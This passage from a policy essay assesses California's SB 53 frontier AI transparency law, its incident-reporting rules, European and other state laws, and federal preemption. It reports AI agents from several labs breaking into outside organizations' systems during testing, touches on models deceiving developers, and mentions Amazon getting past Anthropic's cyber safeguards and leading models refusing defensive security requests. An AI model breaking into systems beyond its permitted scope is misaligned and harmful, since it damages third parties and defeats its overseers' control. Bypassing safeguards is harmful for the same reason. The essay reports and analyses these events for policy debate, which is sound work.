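| What makes an event reportable | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | A demonstrably increased risk of critical harm | Serious harm of a listed kind, including to property |
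| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Attorney general | AI Office |
| Was the July event reportable? | Cal OES says no | Probably | Yes, according to Herbosch |

The European rule also has gaps, and Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond its reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, was already on the market, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. An internal research model did most of the rest. If the next incident involves only unreleased models, a company will have a stronger argument that the Act does not apply.

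A broad duty also does not ensure that companies file reports. In September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on a different incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

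Europe's larger advantage is what officials can do once they hear of an incident. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the AI Office's powers include demanding documents, examining models and ordering a company to reduce a risk. The office can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

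The AI Office has started to use its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organizations, first handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to the Euronews reporting that Constantin cites. By late November, the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand answers to such questions. However, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and OpenAI could argue in court that it does not if the AI Office tried to fine it.

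### The attorney general's investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta is the only California official who can compel OpenAI to produce its records. By September, he had announced an investigation into the hack, according to Mission Local, which does not give the investigation's legal basis or report any findings. In February, by contrast, his office would not say whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex.

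If Bonta relies on SB 53, a charge of failure to report would be hard to prove, because he would have to establish every condition of the deception clause after another state office had said publicly that the incident did not qualify. It would be easier to prove that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, which it must follow whether or not an event is reportable. Bonta could ask whether the company applied the safeguards it had promised for models with these abilities, but he would have to settle which of its documents is legally binding. He could also compare OpenAI's public statements about its precautions with what staff knew in May.

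Ordinary hacking law doesn't fit the incident well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would call it cyber-espionage and probably a crime under federal law. But that law is aimed at people who intend to break in, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not. Hugging Face could try to sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent, but the two companies have so far cooperated.

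An official investigation could also examine how OpenAI handled the early warnings, which it excluded from METR and Redwood Research's review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

### How much the public would have missed

OpenAI disclosed more than SB 53 would have required even if the incident had been reportable. The law's deadline would have been 4 August, counting from 20 July, when staff connected their models to the attack. The report could have been a few lines long, and it would have gone to a state office and been exempt from public records requests. OpenAI (2026) instead published a detailed preliminary account on 21 July. The company also told law enforcement and other authorities, according to a statement KQED cites.

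The public learned about this attack despite the narrow definition, but OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing it. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier and was investigating who was behind it. A company is under much less pressure to disclose that its model escaped if no victim has noticed.

Other incidents from the same months are more worrying. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, describes how they surfaced:

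- Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.
- An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public himself and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.
- Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organizations during tests. According to the hearing's background paper, it discovered this by reviewing its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure.
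- Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing by an outside firm.

KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had no incidents to disclose, and both turned out to have had some.

This is better evidence for the critics than the Hugging Face case alone. Anyone who took the lack of public reports in early July as a sign that frontier models were staying under control would have been wrong, and SB 53 would not have corrected that mistake. But this does not show that the law had made anyone complacent. There was no official count of incidents to reassure the public. The failure also led legislators to question the law openly, and even OpenAI has since called for a stronger one.

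Cal OES's first annual incident report could lawfully list no incidents for 2026 under the agency's reading of SB 53, even though models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organizations' systems that year. A legislator who saw only the total could reasonably conclude that 2026 had been uneventful.

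## Does disclosure slow the race or lend it legitimacy?

Alignment pessimists would still object to SB 53 if every framework were precise, auditors checked every claim and companies reported every incident. Their argument has four steps:

1. The danger comes from building AI systems more capable than people, because nobody knows how to control them. Describing such a system in public does not make it easier to control.
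2. SB 53 does not require a company to stop at any level of disclosed risk. A developer could report that its next model might escape its control and keep training it, unless its own framework ruled that out.
3. A company that files the right documents can tell customers, investors and legislators that the state regulates it.
4. Companies therefore go on racing to build more capable systems, and the public trusts them more than it would have without the law.

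The charge of false reassurance needs all four steps, because the first two are about risk and the last two are about confidence. The claim that nobody could control such systems is a forecast that one year of a state law could not settle. The claim that SB 53 never requires a halt is true. Evidence that compliance improves companies' standing is thin. OpenAI did answer the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by saying it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but it later called for a stronger law, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted to use the existing one as cover.

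### Who makes the argument

The groups best known for this view each make part of the argument, and some of them were discussing other policies.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, "Light-Touch", private companies lead and governments intervene little, which Barnett and Scher say resembles the present. They judge it "extremely unsafe" and list "corporate racing" first among its drawbacks. They wrote in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, and do not discuss the bill, but a law that only requires disclosure clearly belongs in this category. They do not argue that disclosure improves companies' reputations.

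PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has criticized SB 53 directly. Its British branch published a briefing for politicians on the laws of California, New York and the European Union, *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026). On the American laws, it says, "There is no mechanism to halt a deployed model that is causing harm." It adds that no body with the power to block a release evaluates models beforehand, and that companies write their own protocols and run their own tests. This briefing, too, does not address the claim that disclosure lends the race legitimacy.

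The clearest version of that claim is Connor Leahy's, made in 2023 about voluntary safety policies and an international summit. Leahy is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI.

The Future of Life Institute shares much of the pessimists' fear but welcomed SB 53. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025), the institute's head of US policy, called the signing a "landmark moment," said that more work remained, and compared the new protections to those that govern medicines and aircraft. The comparison is too generous, since regulators can keep an unsafe drug or aircraft off the market and SB 53 gives nobody that power over a model. A reader who took it literally would be falsely reassured, even though the institute has no interest in flattering AI companies.

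People who do not expect AI to escape human control have raised similar objections. *Against AI Half Measures*, an essay by legal scholars, counts transparency among four approaches that let lawmakers avoid asking "whether some AI systems should exist at all". Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, which focuses more on schools, jobs and hospitals, calls disclosures necessary and urgent but "far from enough".

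### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

The argument about legitimacy is older than SB 53. In 2023, some AI companies and safety researchers began to promote responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as it scales them up, and to continue only if its safeguards are adequate. The frameworks that SB 53 requires developed from these policies.

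*RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post by an Anthropic employee who had earlier spent three years at MIRI, tried to win over people who wanted a halt. It criticized campaigners for a pause for having no coherent policy, and called good scaling policies "basically necessary as a first step". It treated a scaling policy as a pause with a stated condition for when it would begin.

Opponents of responsible scaling policies thought they gave companies permission to race. An article published by OMFIF (2023), a think tank on central banking and finance, argued that some companies believed they should be free to keep racing if they promised to run tests, and that scaling policies had codified this belief. Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* that Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, accused technology companies of trying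 to "capture" Britain's international summit on AI safety, which he was about to attend. He expected governments to agree there on rules that left the development of "god-like" AI almost unchecked. He said the main aim of responsible scaling was "to provide a framework which looks like something was done".

Critics also complained that supporters were defending an ideal policy, while companies could write weak ones under the same name. Some disliked the word "responsible" in the name because it suggested that following the policy was enough to make the work safe.

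Supporters replied that the policies were a stepping stone. Anthropic, among others, hoped that governments would turn them into binding rules.

Both sides turned out to be partly right. California turned the companies' policies into legal duties, as supporters had hoped. But it made testing and publishing compulsory without requiring anyone to stop, and the largest developers have since weakened their own pledges to pause. The 2023 defense of scaling policies depended on those pledges, and without them a scaling policy is much closer to what Leahy described.

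### The missing power to halt

Critics who say that SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt a model may have either of two powers in mind. One is an official's emergency power to order a company to take a particular model offline while it is doing harm. The other is the power to impose a general halt on building more capable systems.

A state could create an emergency power. SB 1047 would have come close, through court orders and a shutdown requirement. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have let the attorney general seek a court order against a release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though PauseAI UK expected later amendments to remove or weaken this provision. Officials would not need to understand AI very well to use such a power. For example, they could see that a company's AI agents should be stopped if they were breaking into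 other companies' servers.

Most pessimists want a general halt, which California could not deliver alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI abilities while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. If only California stopped its companies, developers elsewhere could continue. Senator Wiener gave a similar reason for not supporting a full pause when he told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download and modify countless models, many developed overseas.

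A licensing system, in which officials would approve safe models and reject dangerous ones, lies between these two. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone could run it, because current methods cannot reliably distinguish a misaligned system from a safe one. They conclude that the world should prepare to stop all development above some level. Defenders of SB 53 start from the same uncertainty but conclude that governments should collect evidence before they restrict anything. The disagreement depends on how much warning the world will get before a system becomes impossible to control.

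### Two firms in a race

A simple example with invented numbers shows when disclosure could slow companies down. Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down and take more care. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 6. If both race, each gets 3, because they spend more and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0.

Now suppose a disclosure law adds a cost *d* to racing, for example because customers read about the risks and leave. The table shows one firm's payoffs.

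| | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm slows | 6 | 0 |
| The firm races | 10 − *d* | 3 − *d* |

Without a disclosure law, *d* is zero and each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down.

A small *d* does not change this. If *d* is 1, a firm whose rival slows down gets 9 from racing and 6 from slowing. A firm whose rival races gets 2 from racing and 0 from slowing. Both firms still race, and the law only lowers each firm's payoff by 1. Racing remains the better choice for any *d* below 3.

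If *d* is between 3 and 4, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At *d* = 3.5, a firm whose rival slows down gets 6.5 by racing and 6 by slowing down, while a firm whose rival races gets −0.5 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The likely result is that one firm races alone. Slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does only when *d* exceeds 4.

Only costs that a firm incurs by racing count toward *d*. If writing a framework costs a careful firm as much as a reckless one, it reduces both firms' payoffs equally, so even a large cost does not change their choice or slow the race.

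The pessimists' claim about legitimacy means that *d* could be negative. Suppose disclosure exposes a racing firm to criticism that lowers its payoff by 2, but the firm can answer that it obeys the state's safety law, which raises its payoff by 2.5 through contracts and goodwill. A careful firm also obeys the law but has little criticism to answer, so it gains nothing. Then *d* is −0.5, and the law has made racing slightly more attractive.

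The law's effect also depends on which firms it covers. If it covers only one of the firms and *d* is 3.5, the covered firm does best to slow down while the other still races, so the uncovered firm takes the lead.

The example leaves out a great deal, including the harm to everyone other than the firms and the many speeds real companies can choose between racing and slowing. But it does show that defenders of disclosure have to establish that it makes recklessness much worse for a firm than care.

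### What could make recklessness expensive

The fine under SB 53 is too small to slow a large company down, so most of the pressure would have to come from other people reacting to what companies disclose.

Customers could leave a company that disclosed serious risks. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, the security researcher Jake Williams suspected a failure in the company's controls. If he was right, he asked, "why would any enterprise ever trust them with sensitive data again?" (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). He made this prediction within a day or so of the announcement, and it does not show that customers left. The same attack also showed how a company's caution can lead customers to use a competitor's model. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because leading American models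 kept refusing requests that looked like hacking.

Insurers could charge reckless developers more or refuse to cover them, and published frameworks would help them tell companies apart. But there is no good public evidence that insurers have changed how fast any frontier developer works, and SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance. Premiums are also poorly suited to the largest risks, because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it along with everyone else.

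Courts could award damages against AI companies, and PauseAI UK says that the companies' risk assessments and incident reports may serve as evidence of negligence, though it expects the laws to strengthen such cases only slightly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is SB 1047 for?* thought that the earlier bill would have worked through lawsuits. In the commenter's scenario, Meta would carry on as before until an accident killed many people. Victims would then find it easier to sue, and AI companies would become more careful only after that.

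**Staff** may have more influence than customers, because only a small number of people can do this work. Many have signed the letter calling for a slowdown. A researcher publicly left Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks, and the company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February. This is evidence that employees care, but a signature puts little pressure on a company if the signer keeps building its models. The evidence also doesn't show that SB 53 made a difference, since these employees could see the risks through their own work.

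Governments have imposed the heaviest burdens so far. In June 2026, Amazon found a way around the safeguards that stopped Anthropic's Fable model from helping with cyberattacks. Kahn and Forlini report that the federal government then put temporary export controls on Fable and on Mythos, the version without those safeguards, and that Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. Around the same time, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The company made the model widely available on 9 July, after talks about safeguards.

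Losing its best products for two weeks might change a company's plans. In this case the loss followed from information about a danger, which supports the general idea behind disclosure. But SB 53 supplied neither the information, which came from another company's testing, nor the power to act on it, which came from Washington.

Large costs would also give companies more reason to conceal that they are cutting corners. If there is only a 50% chance that a company's disclosures reveal the truth, the expected cost of racing is half of *d*, so *d* would have to exceed 8 instead of 4 to make slowing down the better choice in every case. Without audits, the public reaction would therefore have to be much stronger to have the same effect.

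### The case for starting with disclosure

Defenders of disclosure laws can argue that any future limit on AI will need things those laws provide, whether or not disclosure slows anyone down today.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a model for "evidence-generating transparency", and Brookings also presents it as a way to build an evidence base before going further. To ban models that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, for example, Congress would need a test, a passing score and some idea of how existing models perform. Transparency reports supply some of this, but each company chooses its own tests, so Congress could not simply compare the results. The summaries on internal models, which might reveal the most advanced abilities first, are confidential.

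Disclosure laws may also provide a legal vocabulary. In the LessWrong exchange *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, the questioner thought that neither law would do much on its own and asked whether they were symbolic, useful in small ways, or groundwork, just as a law against murder is necessary but useless without police and prisons. A respondent chose groundwork. On this view, the laws establish frontier AI as a thing to regulate and catastrophic risk as the problem to solve, and later laws can attach stronger duties to those terms once reliable outside tests exist.

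A flawed definition can also spread from one law to another. New York and Illinois already share California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If new methods keep producing dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a stronger law that uses that threshold would not cover them either.

The respondent had explained this reasoning more fully in *What is SB 1047 for?*, which describes two kinds of test. The first shows whether a model can do something dangerous, such as deceive people or help make a biological weapon. Researchers can develop these tests with enough labor. The second shows whether a model with such abilities is still safe, and developing these tests requires scientific breakthroughs. When a test first showed that a model had a dangerous ability, the government would ask the company how it planned to keep the model safe. The company's answer would probably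 be poor, officials would say so, and politicians would have to decide what to do. The post calls SB 1047 a "tripwire" that would force this conversation at the right time.

SB 53 provides much less warning of dangerous models because legislators cut the duty to report when a model first reaches a danger threshold. The law still requires a transparency report, but no official has to respond to it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

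One commenter on the earlier post expected such a law to help mainly after a limited catastrophe, when officials could use it to hold companies liable and enforce stricter standards. If no warning came, the commenter expected it to make little difference. The post's author expected the opposite, because a serious warning would produce regulation anyway, while a law already in force might help officials notice a danger that had not yet made the news. SB 53 did not bring OpenAI's internal warning of May 2026 to officials' attention, although the author thought a law would help most in that kind of case.

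### Can a pessimist support the law?

A pessimist can consistently support SB 53 as a first step, because governments cannot enforce a halt on projects they know nothing about. Some pessimists have supported similar laws. Barnett and Scher want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development. They suggest "visibility and transparency reporting requirements" as an example of a light measure that might make this easier later.

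PauseAI UK campaigns for a pause, but it evidently thinks a disclosure law is better than none. After listing the faults of the existing laws, it recommends that Britain start by aligning with them, through published safety protocols, regular audits and prompt incident reports. It would then add pre-release tests by the government's AI Security Institute, with a power to delay or block a model.

Leahy and Gabe, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, object to a common way of reaching that position. They describe people who think AI progress should stop, decide this is politically impossible, and then promote milder policies without saying what they believe. If enough experts do this, legislators will hear only about the mild policies and may conclude that the danger is mild too. Some pessimists made the same objection to SB 1047, which they thought implied that annual safety reports could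 deal with a threat of extinction. The bill's supporters answered that a stricter one would have been even harder to pass.

The objection applies to supporters who don't mention what the laws lack, and they can avoid it by saying so. PauseAI UK recommended that politicians copy the laws and told them in the same document what was missing. Someone who praises SB 53 without ever mentioning that it cannot stop a dangerous model gives legislators false reassurance, whatever the law itself does.

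### What people asked for after a year

By September 2026, a year after Newsom signed SB 53, several groups wanted much more than disclosure, which shows that the law had not reassured everyone who knew it well.

Early that month, Senator Wiener, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Representative Daniel Didech, who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact. The companies would jointly negotiate this "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework and third parties would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The three legislators said it would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The pessimists saw this as a notable admission from the people who had written the disclosure laws.

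A pact could work where a small penalty for racing would not, because each company would slow down only if the others did. In the two-firm example, suppose the firms earn their payoffs every quarter, and each values a gain next quarter at 80% of the same gain now. They agree to slow down, and if one catches the other cheating, both race from then on. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 to each firm in today's terms. Cheating is worth less, 27.6, if the rival discovers it after two quarters. If discovery takes three quarters, cheating is worth more, about 32.1, and the pact fails.

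The result therefore depends on how fast the firms can detect cheating, and disclosure might help them do that. SB 53 helps little, because rivals learn about a model only when its developer releases it. The independent verification that the legislators asked for would help more. Companies might also worry that competition law forbids such a pact, a question Barnett and Scher raise about any agreement among developers to reduce racing.

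The employees' letter also asked for a slowdown. It is harder to dismiss than a similar demand from campaigners because its signatories work at the companies in the race and would lose money if the race slowed.

On 28 September, the Future of Life Institute urged people to press AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It was responding to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by heads of state. The institute had applauded SB 53 less than a year before, so supporting that first step had not stopped it from asking for further limits.

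Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…*, Reason, November 2026). The bill, which has not become law, addresses the pessimists' complaint because it would make the government responsible for stopping development instead of leaving the decision to the companies. Two months earlier, just after the Hugging Face attack, Casar had asked for mandatory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. In November he named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

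## Does a transparency law lead to stronger laws or take their place?

Critics of SB 53 predict that a weak law will satisfy the demand for action and become the most that companies will accept. Defenders predict that later laws will build on SB 53's definitions, its reporting offices and the evidence it collects. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

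If the critics are right that transparency laws take the place of stronger ones, then in 2026 states with stricter bills should have weakened them to match California's SB 53, California should have taken no further action, and Congress should have moved to require disclosure while barring states from going further. If the defenders are right that transparency laws lead to stronger ones, other states should have copied SB 53 and added to it, California should have started to fill the law's gaps, and officials should have used evidence it produced. A stronger law supports the defenders only if SB 53 helped bring it about. That is hard to establish because AI models broke into other companies' systems that year, which could also have prompted stronger laws.

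### How New York's RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

The critics' best evidence comes from New York. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul then had it rewritten on California's model. The table lists the main steps. The votes come from Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, and the later dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

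| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Legislators introduce the bill, with a requirement for outside audits |
| 12 June 2025 | The Senate passes it by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 in California |
| By December 2025 | Hochul proposes a complete rewrite based on SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the act after legislators agree to amend it |
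| 6 January 2026 | Legislators introduce the agreed amendments |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendments |
| 1 January 2027 | Enforcement begins |

Hochul's opening offer was "nearly verbatim" SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). She could insist on it because of a New York custom called the chapter amendment. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as an agreement to sign a bill instead of vetoing it. In return, legislators promise changes and pass them the following year. Hochul at first treated her text as her best offer, and legislators would not accept it, but they eventually won some improvements (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025).

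The June version of New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while the final law allows up to $1 million and $3 million. The final law also drops the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before they release a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendments limited the heaviest duties to a smaller group of companies, defined by revenue as in California (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

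New York still ended up with a stronger law than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, repeat violations carry a higher maximum penalty, and a new state office will monitor the industry. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the act's sponsors called it "a new floor" and said they won it despite millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies.

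It is less clear that SB 53 led New York to drop its audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the legislature passed an audit requirement that negotiators later "quietly stripped." MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes the requirement only as part of the bill as introduced, and says legislators had removed the whistleblower protections in an earlier amendment. Anything legislators cut before June 2025 cannot be the result of SB 53, which California enacted that September.

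Hochul had other reasons to weaken the bill. The industry was lobbying her, and eight days before she signed, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the bill or demanded different cuts. But SB 53 gave her a finished text that another Democratic governor had signed and that the industry could tolerate. Legislators who wanted a stronger law had to justify each departure from it.

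### How Illinois added audits

Illinois's SB 315 copied most of SB 53 and, unlike New York's law, added yearly outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had attacked the company, so the incident played no part in the law's passage.

The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 315, arguing that audits were premature without certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the audit duty does not begin until 2028, and that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task that needs no agreed safety standard. It conceded that auditors can do little with commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and urged other states to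 set standards for the frameworks.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which is evidence against the prediction that companies would treat SB 53 as the most they could accept, at least for the two companies that matter most. A skeptic could reply that a company risks little by supporting a state law if it expects Congress to override it before the audits start. Both companies could also see that a compliance audit would mostly formalize reviews they already allowed.

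The defenders can fairly claim Illinois as a success, because its legislators started from SB 53's definitions and duties and had to argue only about what they added. But the legislators also copied SB 53's faults, including its narrow definition of a reportable incident.

### What California did next

Within a year of SB 53, California also enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, though neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before SB 53 passed, so their passage is weak evidence that a transparency law leads to further laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia as states that have set up a framework for independent verification. Virginia has so far ordered only a study of the idea, according to Future of Privacy Forum's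 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But it did so without a law like SB 53, so interest in AI auditing evidently has sources other than transparency laws.

The governor's office gave the clearest example of the behavior that critics predicted. After the OpenAI incident, Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, and Newsom's spokesperson pointed to SB 53. A former OpenAI employee told the site that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, and Nathan Calvin of Encode said California could already have been setting up mandatory audits. If they are right, choosing the weaker law delayed stronger regulation in California.

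However, the spokesperson was defending a two-year-old veto, not rejecting a new bill, and Newsom signed SB 813 that same September. Politicians can also deflect demands without an existing law to cite. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret signing the 2024 letter against SB 1047, and Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator. No comprehensive federal AI law existed then or exists now.

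### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

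OpenAI asked for two changes, which would require developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

OpenAI's definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would not cover the theft of model weights or a model that deceived its developer without threatening anyone else. The broader reporting rule that Arnold and Llerena propose would reveal much more.

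Critics suspect that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. It had already begun to pay for the safeguards it wanted the law to require, and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would have to hire staff and buy monitoring tools. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not.

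This suspicion is reasonable, but whether it is right depends on which companies the new duties would cover. Duties limited to large frontier developers would apply to companies such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford them. A start-up would be at a disadvantage only if legislators extended the duties to every frontier developer, or if its revenue grew past the threshold. Kimura thought the request could give OpenAI an advantage and still be necessary for safety.

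OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. The request let it present itself as responsible, and by describing its unreleased models as dangerous, it also advertised how capable they were. Calvin found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

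OpenAI published the request ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, too late to show whether legislators were willing to act on it. The session apparently ended without any change to SB 53, so the July attack would be no more reportable today than it was then. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

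OpenAI calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Calvin said this sounded like "normal federalism". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants the national standard to include mandatory safety rules and a way to pause development. But a national standard could also stop states from passing stronger laws, which has become the main dispute in Congress.

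### The fight over a federal law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The technology industry has wanted it to preempt state AI laws since before SB 53 passed. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration then tried other means, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. The executive order of 11 December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, it set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share models with the government before release. At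 the end of September, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale.

Members of Congress have proposed much more than the White House asked for. The table compares their main proposals on frontier AI with the failed moratorium.

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Set no federal safety duties | Blocked for ten years |
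| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Require disclosure and outside verification every six months | Blocked for three years if they regulate model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Require disclosure and audits, and allow emergency orders | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports blocked |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Create a duty of care and a power to block releases | Overridden |
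| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Revise the July bill | Allowed |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it took most of its disclosure duties from SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. But it would have stopped states from enforcing those laws. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been hurt. It would also have let attorneys general seek court orders against developers, which SB 53 does not do.

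Opponents thought the exchange was bad. A letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, published by the watchdog group Check My Ads, said the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, met some of these objections. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate.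 If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 90 days, and could renew the suspension. Breaking such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

None of this resembles a transparency-only law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The prediction that Congress would require only disclosure has not come true in the bills themselves.

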